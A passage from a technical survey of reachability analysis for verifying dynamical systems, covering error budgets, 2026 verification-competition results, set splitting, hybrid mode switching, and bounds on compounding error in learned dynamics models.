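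The *RAZeR* data include a clear example of the fifth test. With Girard's method on a model of enzyme activity, raising the order from 3 to 20 cut the final size from 1.69 to 0.06 and lengthened the run from 38 s to 43 s. Nearly all of the original width was therefore excess from reduction. On a biological model called BIO, the same change narrowed the enclosure by only 9 per cent, so raising the order further would probably narrow it little more.

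### An error budget for linear systems

For linear systems, a program can do much of this diagnosis automatically. *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that chooses the time steps and zonotope orders to keep the error within a permitted ε. The error is the greatest distance from any point in the enclosure to its nearest reachable state.

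The algorithm divides ε among three kinds of error:

- Reduction errors add up over time. Their allowance rises in a straight line from zero to a fraction ζ of ε at the end of the horizon.
- Errors in computing the effect of disturbances also add up. Their allowance rises in the same way to the remaining (1 − ζ) of ε.
- Some errors affect only the current time step, such as the error from treating a curved trajectory as nearly straight. They may use whatever part of ε is free at that moment.

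Suppose ε is 0.1, ζ is 0.2 and the horizon is 10 s. After 5 s, reduction may have used up to 0.01 and disturbance errors up to 0.04, which leaves at least 0.05 for the current step. Because the allowances rise gradually, the early steps can't use up the whole budget.

If a step's error exceeds its allowance, the algorithm halves the step and tries again. Halving cuts the step's disturbance error to about a quarter but its allowance only to half, so the error eventually falls within the allowance. Errors that affect only the current step shrink at least in proportion to its length, while their allowance stays above zero. The algorithm can also skip reduction if necessary. It therefore finishes in finite time for any positive ε. The proof depends on the wrapping-free method, since otherwise later steps could amplify errors already counted in the budget.

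Knowing the error also gives an inner approximation. If the enclosure is accurate to within ε, every point that stays inside it when moved by ε in any direction must be reachable. For one variable, an enclosure from 0 to 10 with ε = 0.05 gives an inner approximation from 0.05 to 9.95. In higher dimensions, Wetzlinger and colleagues replace the ball of radius ε with a diamond-like shape with only two corners per variable. This keeps the calculation manageable but requires a more accurate enclosure, ten times more accurate with 100 variables.

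The verification program starts with an ε estimated from simulations and computes the enclosure and the inner approximation. The system is safe if the enclosure satisfies the safety requirement, and unsafe if the inner approximation violates it. Otherwise, the program reduces ε to between 10 and 90 per cent of its previous value and repeats the calculation.

This outer loop can run forever if the reachable set touches the unsafe set at a single boundary point, because no positive ε is then small enough to decide whether the system is safe. The method also can't prove a system unsafe if some variables have no uncertainty, because the reachable set is then flat and the inner approximation is empty. Wetzlinger and colleagues suggest searching for a violation with simulations instead.

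In tests, the program verified all eight safe benchmarks and identified both unsafe ones. The harder unsafe case, a 270-variable model of part of the International Space Station, took 191 s and three rounds.

The algorithm is still in use in 2026. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) describes the linear category of an annual competition between verification tools. Its random benchmarks are a good test of automation because the server generates them during the evaluation, so developers can't tune their tools to them in advance. CORA, a MATLAB toolbox that includes the algorithm, solved a random system with 500 variables in 7.8 s. JuliaReach, which used a simple loop that halved the time step, returned no result at that size. On a heat-flow model with 1,000 variables, CORA took 3 s, but neither tool solved the version with a million.

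### Results on nonlinear systems

Nonlinear systems have no comparable guarantee, and results depend much more on the tool and its settings. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, July 2026) covers the competition's nonlinear category. Four of its benchmarks involve purely continuous motion. The table gives run times in seconds for the four tools that propagate sets, using the most difficult version of each benchmark.

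| Benchmark | Horizon | Ariadne | CORA | DynIbex | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following a planned path | length of the path | not supported | 152 | 573 | 32 |
| Robertson's chemical reaction | 40 | 594 | 310 | 6,432 | 217 |
| Two coupled oscillators | 7 | did not finish | 571 | 1,028 | 0.4 |
| Laub–Loomis enzyme model | 20 | 299 | 248 | 1,820 | 0.9 |

The enzyme model also shows how much enclosures can differ. It has seven variables and settles towards an equilibrium. Each variable starts within W of a given value, so its starting range is 2W wide. The next table gives the width of the fourth variable's range at time 20.

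| Starting set | JuliaReach | CORA | Ariadne | DynIbex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W = 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| W = 0.05 | 0.019 | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.40 |
| W = 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.060 | 0.21 | 2.07 |

All four tools aim to produce sound enclosures, so the true range should be no wider than the narrowest one. At W = 0.1, that limit is 0.031, so at least 98 per cent of the 2.07 width DynIbex reported is excess. Increasing W tenfold widened the DynIbex enclosure about 200-fold and the JuliaReach enclosure tenfold. The settings varied between runs, and DynIbex had even split the largest starting set into 64 parts, but the pattern still suggests a nonlinear error that grows with the set. Running a second tool is therefore a useful addition to the diagnostic procedure.

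In Robertson's reaction, the three concentrations always add up to 1, so any width in their computed sum is excess. The benchmark requires this width to stay below 10⁻⁵ at time 40, although some of the reactions are far faster than others. All four tools met this limit. In the hardest version, JuliaReach achieved a width of 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ in about 320,000 steps, while CORA achieved 8.3 × 10⁻⁶ in about 26,000. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover, proved in 0.2 s that the sum never changes, without computing an enclosure.

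The coupled oscillators were the hardest case. Their coupling strength can be anywhere from 1 to 3, which makes the dynamics strongly nonlinear. Ariadne would have needed too many splits to finish in a reasonable time. CORA divided the starting set into 13 parts and added two artificial switching surfaces to shrink the set as it crossed them, because otherwise its enclosure would have grown far too large. DynIbex needed 363 runs for a partial worst-case analysis, which fixed one variable at a time at an extreme value. JuliaReach finished in under half a second with Taylor models.

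Run times aren't always comparable, however, because tools don't always guarantee the same thing. In the car benchmark, disturbances may change at any moment, but JuliaReach treats them as unknown constants. Its result took 32 s to compute, compared with 152 s for CORA's, but unlike CORA's it doesn't cover cases such as a gust that changes direction.

PRoTECT, another entrant, searches for a *barrier certificate*, a function that defines a boundary no trajectory can cross. It proved the enzyme model safe for unlimited time in 4.4 s. For the same model, KeYmaera X certified a Taylor model only up to time 0.1, in 23 million proof steps.

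### Results on neural-network controllers

When a neural network controls the system, the program also has to enclose the network's possible outputs each time the controller acts. A loose enclosure widens the next set of states, which widens the next set of outputs.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) sets out 12 benchmarks of this kind. Their horizons are short. The longest is 40 s, for one spacecraft docking with another, and others include 1 s for a single pendulum, 2 s for an aeroplane, 5 s for a quadrotor and for a car's cruise control, and 20 s for a cart on a spring.

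CORA ran 23 versions of these problems. It proved 14 safe or successful, found violations in 7 and left 2 undecided. Most runs took less than 10 s, but the quadrotor, with 12 state variables, took 33 s. Some of the proofs cover less than the full problem. For a pole balanced on a cart, CORA succeeded only with each range in the starting set shrunk to 40 per cent of its original width. For aircraft collision avoidance, the pilot may choose among several accelerations, but CORA checked only one at each step, either the middle or the worst.

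The docking problem was one of the two undecided cases. Each of the craft's two position coordinates starts anywhere in a range 36 m wide, and its speed must stay below a limit that depends on its distance from the target. The simulated trajectories looked stable, but the enclosure grew explosively over the 40 s horizon, and CORA gave no answer after 95 s of computation. The spacecraft's own dynamics are linear in this model, so the growth probably comes from enclosing the network's outputs over such a wide range of positions. Sasaki and colleagues don't report a test that would confirm this.

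How the network was trained can matter as much as the choice of set. In a navigation benchmark, a robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal within 6 s. One controller was trained on individual states with standard reinforcement learning, and another with the same architecture was trained on whole sets of possible states. CORA verified the set-trained controller in 2.3 s. It took 412 s to verify the other, and could do so only by repeatedly splitting the set.

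## Splitting the set and the growth in the number of cases

When an enclosure is too wide, a program can cut the starting set into pieces and enclose the states reachable from each piece separately. The union of the results is still sound, because every starting state lies in some piece. It is also usually tighter, because most methods add less error to a smaller set.

When x is between 0 and 1, the true range of x − x² is 0 to 0.25, but interval arithmetic gives −1 to 1. Splitting the range of x into two halves narrows the combined result to −0.5 to 0.75. Four equal pieces give −0.25 to 0.5, and ten give −0.1 to 0.35. Methods that linearise the dynamics gain more from each cut, because their error grows roughly with the square of the set's width.

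Many small pieces can also enclose a curved set more closely than any single convex shape can. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (Zhang and Yap, 2026) gives an example in which the points of a line segment from −1 to 1 rise at a rate equal to the square of their position along the segment. After one unit of time, they form an arc of a parabola. Any convex enclosure of the arc must include a point that differs from every reachable state by at least 0.62 in at least one coordinate. The paper's program instead covers the arc with small boxes, using 213 for a tolerance of 0.3, 2,389 for 0.1 and 46,421 for 0.02.

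Splitting can't reduce real spread, since the pieces together still have to cover every reachable state. It also works badly for disturbances that change over time. A program can split the range of an unknown constant, such as a car's mass, once at the start. But the strength of a gust can fall in a different part of its range at every step, so the program would have to check every sequence of parts.

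### The cost in many dimensions

Cutting each axis into p intervals splits the set for a system with n state variables into pⁿ pieces, each of which needs its own run. With ten intervals per axis, two variables need 100 runs, six need a million, and the 12 variables of a quadrotor need 10¹². At a millisecond per run, a million runs take 17 minutes and 10¹² take about 32 years. The runs are independent, so many processors can share them, but this divides the total time by at most the number of processors.

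A longer horizon needs smaller pieces. Suppose the distance between trajectories can grow by a factor of e^(μT) over a horizon T, where μ is the one-sided constant that Liu and colleagues use. A piece that has to end up narrower than ε must then start narrower than about ε·e^(−μT). For a starting set of width w, Zhang and Yap prove that the number of runs is at most proportional to

(2w·e^(μT)/ε)ⁿ

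This upper bound grows with the horizon at the same exponential rate as the sampling bound of Liu and colleagues, but many problems need far fewer runs.

Splitting can also compensate for wrapping, but the number of pieces can grow. Zhang and Yap tried it on Moore's rotating square. When the program stored upright boxes between steps, it needed more and more pieces during one revolution to stay within the tolerance. With Lohner's method, it needed 85 boxes at each of the nine times they checked. It therefore makes sense to improve the propagation before splitting.

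### Following only the boundary

If a differential equation has exactly one solution from each starting state, two different trajectories can't be in the same state at the same time. As the set evolves, points that start on its boundary therefore stay on the boundary, and points that start inside stay inside. A program can propagate only the faces of the starting box and fill in the inside at the end.

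Splitting only the boundary of the set saves less than one might expect. A box in n dimensions has 2n faces, so with p pieces per axis, the boundary has 2n·pⁿ⁻¹ pieces, compared with pⁿ for the whole set. With ten pieces per axis, this is 40 instead of 100 for two variables and 600 instead of 1,000 for three. The counts are equal at five variables, and beyond that the boundary has more pieces than the whole set. Althoff and colleagues also doubt that splitting the boundary is usually worthwhile, because it lowers the dimension by only one and creates many surface pieces.

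In Zhang and Yap's tests, the boundary method was sometimes faster than the full method and sometimes slower. On a two-variable model of a nerve cell, followed to time 4, the boundary method took 0.13 s and the full method 1.22 s. On the Lorenz system, a chaotic model with three variables, the boundary method took 12.6 s and the full method 4.0 s.

How fast the work grows with the horizon depends on the system. In tests on the Van der Pol oscillator, which has two variables, the boundary method needed at most 10 starting boxes up to time 2 but 56 at time 4. The paper's text gives run times of under 0.31 s and about 20 s for these horizons, while its table lists 0.15 s and 2.4 s. By either set of figures, doubling the horizon made the run at least 15 times as long. On a simple quadratic system, the same change raised the number of boxes only from 8 to 11.

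The boundary method is invalid if different states can merge. This can happen in systems that react to past states as well as the present one, for example through a slow sensor. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2018) prove in *Over- and Under-Approximating Reach Sets for Perturbed Delay Differential Equations* that the boundary still maps to the boundary if the delay is short enough. Their limit on the delay is lower when the dynamics depend more strongly on the present and past states.

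### Splitting only where the set grows

Cutting every region equally wastes effort where trajectories draw together anyway. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, choose the cuts during the run. Their method is for systems in which a neural network updates the control input at set times. Between two updates, the program handles each box as follows:

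1. It follows the box for a fraction of the interval, such as a tenth, and measures how much the width changes.
2. It uses this rate to predict the width at the end of the interval.
3. If the prediction exceeds a chosen limit, it goes back and halves the box along every axis. This gives 2ⁿ smaller boxes, and it repeats the test on each.
4. Otherwise, it follows the box to the next update.

Bounding the network's outputs is usually the slowest part of the calculation. The program therefore does this only for the first few levels of cutting, and for smaller boxes it reuses the bounds of the larger box that contains them.

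Harapanahalli and colleagues derive an error bound with three terms, which come from the starting width of the box, the looseness of the network bounds and the disturbance. If the local growth rate c is positive, all three grow exponentially with time. Smaller boxes reduce the first term and additional network checks reduce the second, but neither reduces the disturbance.

The method took 0.83 s on a two-variable model of position and speed over five steps, and gave a final set with an area of 0.0075. The same reachability method with equal cuts at the start took 1.47 s and gave an area of 0.0090, and a rival program with 16 equal pieces took 3.15 s and gave 0.0100. The gain was smaller on a vehicle with four variables, where the run time fell from 4.3 s to 3.3 s and the final volume fell by 2 per cent.

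### Systems that switch between modes

Cases also multiply when the system itself switches from one set of dynamics to another, as when a thermostat turns on a heater or a robot's foot touches the ground. A *hybrid automaton* describes such a system with four ingredients:

- *Modes*, each with its own dynamics.
- A *staying condition* for each mode, which the state has to satisfy as long as the system is in that mode.
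- Jumps between modes, each with a *guard*, the condition that triggers or permits the jump.
- A *reset* for each jump, which can change the state instantly.

*Reachability Analysis of Non-Linear Hybrid Systems Using Taylor Models* (Chen, 2015) gives the example of a bouncing ball, with one mode for falling and one for rising. The guard for the jump from falling to rising is a height of zero. The reset replaces the velocity v with −0.8v, so the ball leaves the ground at 80 per cent of its impact speed. When v reaches zero, the ball returns to the falling mode with its state unchanged.

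In some models the system must jump as soon as it reaches a guard, while in others it may wait. Althoff and colleagues note that most simulators make the system jump immediately, while most reachability tools allow it to wait. A reachability tool may therefore cover delayed jumps that the simulator never produces.

A program follows a set through a guard crossing in five steps:

1. It propagates the set in the current mode and removes any states that violate the staying condition.
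2. It intersects the set at each time step with each guard.
3. It applies the reset to every intersection that isn't empty and records the time.
4. If the result lies inside a set that it has already explored in the new mode, it discards the result. Otherwise, it adds the result to a waiting list.
5. It takes the next set from the list and starts again.

The fourth step can end the analysis early. In a small example in *Reachability analysis of linear hybrid systems via block decomposition* (2019), only the last two sets of a sequence meet the guard, and after the jump both lie inside a set that the program has already explored. Chen also limits the horizon and the number of jumps. Both limits are necessary because an idealised ball bounces infinitely often in a finite time, with each bounce shorter than the last.

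### How the cases multiply

If a system can enter any of three modes at each of 10 switches, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible sequences of modes. With 20 switches there are about 3.5 billion.

Even a single guard with one possible next mode can produce many cases. As *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* points out, a set that moves straight towards a guard can overlap it for many consecutive time steps, and each overlap is a new starting set. A set of width w moving at speed v takes about w/(v·Δt) steps of length Δt to pass through. A set 1 m wide that crosses at 1 m/s in steps of 0.01 s therefore produces about 100 starting sets, and a second crossing of the same kind can turn these into 10,000. Halving Δt doubles the number of new sets at each crossing.

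If the set moves almost parallel to the guard, v is small and the set straddles the guard for much longer. At v = 0.01 m/s, the same set would take 10,000 steps to cross. In a *tangential crossing*, trajectories only graze the guard. Some enter the new mode and soon leave it, while their neighbours never enter, so states that started close together end up with different switching histories.

### Keeping or merging the branches

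A program can limit the number of cases at a crossing in several ways, most of which widen the enclosure.

| Choice at a crossing | Sets to continue from | Effect on width |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every branch | multiply at each crossing | no excess from merging |
| Merge all branches into one hull | one per next mode | adds all the space between the branches |
| Cluster nearby branches | a few per next mode | adds the space within each cluster |
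| Store the branches in one nonconvex set | one, but more complicated each time | can be exact |
| Map the set directly onto the guard | one per guard | adds the error of the mapping |

The space between branches matters most when it contains unsafe states. Suppose a car can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right. Both branches are safe, but their hull contains the obstacle, so the proof fails if the program merges them. The program should keep the branches separate until the car has passed the obstacle, then merge them if they come together again.

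The excess added by merging also carries over to later steps. Althoff and colleagues warn that clustering causes its own wrapping effect, which can quickly make the error explode. They describe a method that measures the error of each possible cluster and finds the smallest number of clusters by solving a graph-colouring problem.

Nonconvex sets avoid this excess but are more complicated. According to *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2024), the intersection with a guard is often far from convex even under very simple linear dynamics. Constrained polynomial zonotopes can represent it exactly as a single set, even if the guard is curved. *Hybrid zonotopes* (2021) adds symbols with two possible values to an ordinary zonotope, so that each combination of values stands for one branch. Sixteen such symbols are enough to label all 59,049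 sequences in the example above. But a program still has to search through the combinations to check the set against an unsafe region, and this search can take exponential time in the worst case.

The intersection can be hard to compute, so some methods avoid it. *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (2019) lists two that need only basic set operations. Guard mapping sends the states just before the crossing directly to the guard. Time scaling slows the motion near the guard so that the set flattens against it. Which method works best depends on the system.

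Chen's *domain contraction* narrows the ranges of the symbols in a Taylor model instead of cutting the set. Suppose the state is 1 + a·t, where a lies between −1 and 1 and the time t between 0 and 0.4, and the guard covers states from 1.2 to 1.4. Only values of a from 0.5 to 1 and times from 0.2 to 0.4 can reach the guard. The program keeps the same formula with these smaller ranges, which gives states from 1.1 to 1.4. The result includes some states below 1.2, outside the guard, but the program can carry it forward like any other Taylor model.

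### Results on switching systems

The 2026 competition described by Geretti and colleagues includes a test of tangential crossings. Two populations, predators and prey, follow a cycle around an equilibrium and return to their starting values after about 3.64 time units. The guard is a circle of radius 0.161 around the equilibrium. All trajectories cross the lower half of the circle, but they pass so close to the upper half that some enter and others miss. A tool therefore has to find some final sets with two crossings, some with four, and none with an odd number. The box around all the final sets must also have an area below 0.01.

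In the second benchmark, a spacecraft approaches a space station from about 900 m away along one axis and 400 m along the other. It switches controllers when it is 100 m away along the first axis, and it can abort at any time between 120 and 150 minutes, after which it drifts without thrust. A tool has to prove that, over 200 minutes, the craft stays within a cone and below a speed limit during the final approach, and never hits the station after an abort. The original speed limit was impossible to meet, so the organisers raised it by 10 per cent.

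| Tool | Predator–prey: time | Predator–prey: final area | Spacecraft: time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariadne | 81 s | 0.00025 | did not finish |
| CORA | 9.6 s | 0.0089 | 37 s |
| DynIbex | 21 s | 0.00065 | 141 s |
| JuliaReach | 1.6 s | 0.00009 | 61 s |

The populations follow the same equations inside and outside the circle, so the crossings don't add real spread. If JuliaReach's enclosure is sound, at least 98 per cent of CORA's area is excess, though that area is still within the limit. JuliaReach split the starting range into five parts per dimension, which may account for some of the difference. KeYmaera X proved in 1.7 s that a certain combination of the two populations never changes, so each trajectory stays on its own closed curve. It didn't prove how many times the trajectories cross the circle.

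For the spacecraft, the abort causes most of the difficulty. CORA used steps of 0.05 minutes during the final approach, so the 30-minute abort window can produce 600 starting sets. CORA enclosed the intersections with the guards in an overlap of several zonotopes, while JuliaReach clustered the intersections. Ariadne had no way to recombine its branches and generated too many to finish, although the guard has a very simple shape.

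The third benchmark, a model of a power grid with 15 state variables, involves switches but no branching. A fault starts at 0.1 s and ends at 0.13 s, so a tool can analyse the periods before, during and after it in sequence. CORA did this in 299 s. The other tools couldn't solve the problem, for various reasons including the number of variables and the algebraic equations linking them.

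## Bounding the error of a learned dynamics model over many steps

In the benchmarks described so far, engineers wrote down the equations of motion. Many robots and AI agents instead use a *learned dynamics model*, usually a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The same set methods apply if the network's one-step error has a known bound, ε. The program then treats the error as a disturbance no larger than ε. If the real error exceeds ε at even one step, the enclosure is no longer guaranteed to contain the real state.

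### Bounding the error of a single step

The simplest bound uses distance from the data. Suppose the real dynamics have a known Lipschitz constant L, and a new state lies a distance d from the nearest recorded one. The real outcome differs from the recorded outcome by at most L·d. If the network reproduces the recorded outcome exactly and has Lipschitz constant L′, its prediction for the new state differs from the recorded outcome by at most L′·d, so its error is at most (L + L′)·d.

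Wang (2026) proves in *Certified World Models* that, without further assumptions, no model can guarantee a worst-case error below L·d. Guaranteeing an error of at most ε everywhere therefore requires every state to lie within ε/L of a recording, which is 0.005 when L = 2 and ε = 0.01. If distance means the largest difference in any coordinate, a cube with sides of 1 needs 100 recordings per axis however large the network is, or 10,000 in total for two variables and 10¹² for six.

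The data don't determine L either. Two recordings can give a lower bound on L, but the dynamics may be steeper somewhere between them. When objects collide, L may not be finite. For example, two falling balls may start a time step in almost the same state, but if one hits the floor just before the step ends and the other just after, they end the step moving in opposite directions.

A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model that gives both a prediction and a standard deviation σ at every state. σ is small near the data and grows with distance from them. With a chosen probability, the real function lies within β·σ of the prediction at all states simultaneously, where β depends on limits on the measurement noise and the function's complexity. The user must supply these limits and a *kernel*, a formula for how closely the outcomes at two states are related. If the kernel assumes a smoother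 function than the real one, σ is too small where data are missing. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (Lambert, Pister and Calandra, 2022) adds that Gaussian processes haven't scaled as well as neural networks to many variables and large datasets.

In *reachset conformance*, engineers enlarge the model's disturbance sets until its reachable sets contain every recorded trajectory. This requires no assumption about smoothness, but the result covers only the recorded behaviour, so recordings of a car on dry roads give no bound on the model's error on ice.

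One can still ask how likely the next error is to exceed all the recorded ones. If the n recorded errors and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order is equally likely, the new one is the largest with probability 1/(n + 1). *Conformal prediction* extends this argument to any chosen probability α of exceeding the bound:

1. Keep n recordings out of the training data and compute the model's error on each.
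2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Use the k-th smallest as the bound, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 recordings and α = 0.05, the bound is the 95th smallest error, and a new error has at least a 95 per cent probability of staying within it. This probability is an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have drawn. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) also works out the coverage for a single calibration set, which varies from set to set. At this size, about one set in ten gives a bound that holds less than 92 per cent of the time.

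| Method | What it assumes | What it covers | Far from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound | an upper limit on L | every state | the bound grows in proportion to distance |
| Gaussian process | a suitable kernel and limits on noise and complexity | all states at once, with a chosen probability | the bound widens, but too little if the kernel is wrong |
| Reachset conformance | future behaviour resembles the recordings | the recorded trajectories | no guarantee |
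| Conformal prediction | new cases are exchangeable with the recorded ones | one new case, with a chosen probability | no guarantee, and the bound may not widen |

### From one step to many

If the dynamics are random, the model and the real system each give a probability distribution over next states, so a proof needs a distance between distributions. The *Wasserstein distance* is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* motivates this choice with an example in which the real system randomly adds or subtracts c₁, while the model randomly adds or subtracts c₂. The Wasserstein distance is |c₁ − c₂|, so it is small when the model is nearly correct. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure, is infinite unless c₁ and c₂ are equal.

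The paper's 2018 theorem requires the Wasserstein distance between predicted and real next states to be at most Δ for every state and every action. For a fixed sequence of n actions, the distance after n steps is then at most

Δ·(1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹)

This is the sum from the first section, with Δ in place of ε. K is the smaller of the Lipschitz constants of the model and the real dynamics. Engineers who don't know the real constant can therefore use the model's, which they can bound by analysing the network. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) uses the learned model's constant, while *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) uses that of the real dynamics.

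For linear systems without randomness, the bound is exact in the worst case. If the real system multiplies a number by 1.1 at each step and the model does the same but adds 0.01, the two differ by 0.98 after 25 steps, which matches the formula.

This theorem is not enough for a safety proof, because the Wasserstein distance is an average. A distance of 0.01 can mean that every outcome is off by 0.01, or that one outcome in a hundred is off by 1. The theorem also assumes the actions are fixed in advance. If a controller reacts to the state with a Lipschitz constant Lπ, the growth factor in *On Training in Imagination* (2026) becomes L·(1 + Lπ). With L = 0.8 and Lπ = 0.5, this is 1.2, so the bound grows exponentially even if the controller stabilizes the system. This happens because Lπ measures how strongly the controller reacts, but not whether its reactions reduce deviations.

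Many learned models predict a *latent state*, a short list of numbers that a network computes from camera images or other raw data. We can infer little about the physical world from a bound on the latent error until we convert it into a bound on the error in observations. *MotionCore* (2026), which covers a model that simulates rigid objects for video, does this by multiplying the latent error by the Lipschitz constant of the decoder (the network that turns latent states back into observations) and accounting separately for the decoder's own error. It notes that the resulting bound is informative only if the latent dynamics barely expand distances.

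### Why an average test error is not enough

Developers usually report a model's average error on test data, but the multi-step bounds require a limit on the error at every state and action the prediction passes through. Suppose a model's error is 0.001 on 99 per cent of states and 0.5 on the rest. Its average error is only 0.006, but a prediction that passes through 100 states at random has a 63 per cent chance of reaching at least one where the error is 0.5.

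To keep the proof sound, the program can check after each step that the new enclosure still lies in the region where the error bound ε holds. If any part of the enclosure leaves that region, the proof has to stop at that step.

Planning makes the problem worse because a planner picks, from many actions, the one with the best predicted result, which may be one the model overestimates. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) therefore combines the error on the training data with a measure of how far the planner's actions depart from those in the data. A model with a small test error can fail this check if the planner tends to pick actions that the data barely cover.

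Wang reports results from a simulated robot arm that pushes an object to a target. The model's latent state gave the object's position to within 1 cm, yet the planner that used it succeeded in only about 7 per cent of episodes, compared with 33 per cent for the simple scripted controller that had produced the training data. Wang attributes the failure to the planner choosing actions outside the training data, where the model's predictions were wrong. Training five models and penalising actions for which their predictions differed didn't help.

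Distance from the training data can serve as a warning only if unfamiliar scenes lie far from that data. In *ATLAS*, Fang, Yao and Cheng (2026) tested how well this distance predicted planning failures in a task where a model pushes a T-shaped block into place. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is no better than chance, distances between features inside the image encoder scored 0.76, but distances between the final latent states used for planning scored 0.44. A Lipschitz bound on the latent dynamics uses distances in that same latent space, where an unfamiliar scene can lie close to the training data.

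### Conformal bounds for whole trajectories

One can apply conformal prediction to several steps at once instead of adding up one-step bounds. Separate trajectories are exchangeable if their starting states and disturbances are drawn independently from the same distributions and the controller stays the same, but the steps within a single trajectory aren't, because each depends on the one before.

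*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) compares two ways of bounding the error over a whole trajectory. The simpler method bounds each step separately and adds up the probabilities of failure. For 95 per cent confidence over 50 steps, each step needs 99.9 per cent confidence, which requires at least 999 calibration trajectories. The tighter method gives each trajectory a single score, such as its largest weighted error across all steps. Nineteen trajectories are then enough for a 95 per cent bound, although with so few the bound is just the largest score among them.

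The score can also measure safety directly. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) adds up how far each trajectory departs from a requirement to reach a target while avoiding obstacles. The resulting guarantee covers the controller and the model's errors together and doesn't require a Lipschitz constant.

Error bounds that depend on the state can be narrower than bounds that depend only on time. In a case study in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025), the state-dependent bounds gave much smaller reachable sets and contained 95.2 per cent of 2,000 test trajectories, compared with 94.2 per cent for the time-based bounds.

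All of these results are probabilistic. If an engineer runs a system 1,000 times with a 95 per cent bound, about 50 runs may leave the predicted set. As with sets estimated from sampled simulations, nothing limits how far those runs can stray. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) makes the same point about conformal sets. The guarantee no longer holds when the controller changes, because the new trajectories do not come from the distribution used for calibration.

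### Experiments on what makes errors compound

Lambert and colleagues looked for the cause of compounding error by changing one property of a system at a time. Their main test system was linear, with three state variables, random noise, and eigenvalues they could set. They also trained models on simulations of a pole balanced on a cart, a robot arm and a quadrotor, and on recordings from a real 27-gram quadrotor and a four-legged robot. The models included single neural networks, groups of networks that also predict their own uncertainty, and simple linear models.

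The system's own dynamics had the most effect on how the error grew. When the eigenvalues were well below 1, the error soon levelled off. As they approached 1 it grew quickly, and above 1 it grew too fast to plot. More noise raised the error but didn't make it compound faster. Increasing the number of state variables from 3 to 81 also had little effect on how fast it compounded, as long as the strength of the dynamics stayed the same.

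The choice of model had a less consistent effect, and the ranking of model types changed from one robot to the next. On the linear system, the depth and size of the network made little difference. On the real quadrotor, models trained on data with a lower control frequency were more accurate over the same period because they took fewer steps to cover it.

These results agree with the formula, in which L controls the error's growth and ε only scales it. In most cases, the error levelled off only after the predictions had become useless for control. The experiments measured medians and percentiles on test trajectories, so they describe typical errors and give no worst-case bound.

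### Predicting a distant state directly

A model can avoid feeding its own errors back into itself by predicting the state K steps ahead in one go. Li and colleagues trained such a model, which takes the starting state and the whole sequence of actions and returns only the final state. If δ(K) is its largest possible error at that horizon, it has a smaller bound than step-by-step prediction when

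δ(K) < ε·(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴷ⁻¹)

With ε = 0.01 again, the right-hand side after 100 steps ranges from 0.1 at L = 0.9 to about 1,380 at L = 1.1. Direct prediction can therefore help most in expansive systems. In the contracting system with L = 0.9, its error after 100 steps has to be below 0.1 to satisfy the inequality.

However, the direct model has more to learn. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (2026) describes the choice as a trade-off between compounding errors and a harder estimation problem. It also considers a compromise, in which a one-step model is trained by penalising its errors over the whole sequence.

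Li and colleagues compared their model with two others, ADM and MoSim, on simulated robots. ADM composes short predictions and was trained on at most three steps. MoSim builds the physics of rigid bodies into a neural network. The table gives the mean squared error for a running robot called Cheetah, on data from a skilled controller with some random actions mixed in.

| Steps ahead | Direct model | ADM | MoSim |
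|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| 16 | 0.29 | 17.4 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 25.6 | 11.0 |
| 200 | 1.38 | 34.1 | became unstable |

The direct model was less accurate in some tests. When the robot moved at random, MoSim had an error of 0.32 at 200 steps, compared with 0.51 for the direct model. For a hopping robot on the mixed data, both of the other models predicted a single step more accurately.

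Much of the advantage came from the training. Li and colleagues retrained ADM on sequences of up to 100 steps for a walking humanoid, which cut its error at 200 steps from 0.89 to 0.35, close to the direct model's 0.32. However, its one-step error rose from 0.14 to 0.34, so a developer comparing the two versions by one-step error would have chosen the original, which was far worse at long range.

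These figures are averages over test data, so they do not measure δ(K). A proof would need a bound for every starting state and every action sequence. The Cheetah has 18 state variables and 6 action variables, so a one-step model has 24 inputs, while a direct model for 100 steps has 618. Covering a 618-dimensional space with recordings, as the Lipschitz bound requires, is hopeless, so direct prediction can be harder to certify even when it is more accurate over long horizons.

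### How long a rollout can be trusted

A *rollout* is a long prediction that a model makes step by step. Wang estimates how long it stays useful from the *Lyapunov exponent* λ, the average exponential rate at which nearby trajectories separate. If the initial error is ε and the largest tolerable error is M, the horizon in an expanding direction is about

ln(M/ε)/λ

With M/ε = 100 and λ = 0.1 per step, this gives 46 steps. Conserved quantities are an exception, even in a chaotic system. If a model changes a quantity that should stay constant by at most 0.001 per step, the error in that quantity takes at least 100 steps to exceed 0.1, because these errors add up without compounding.

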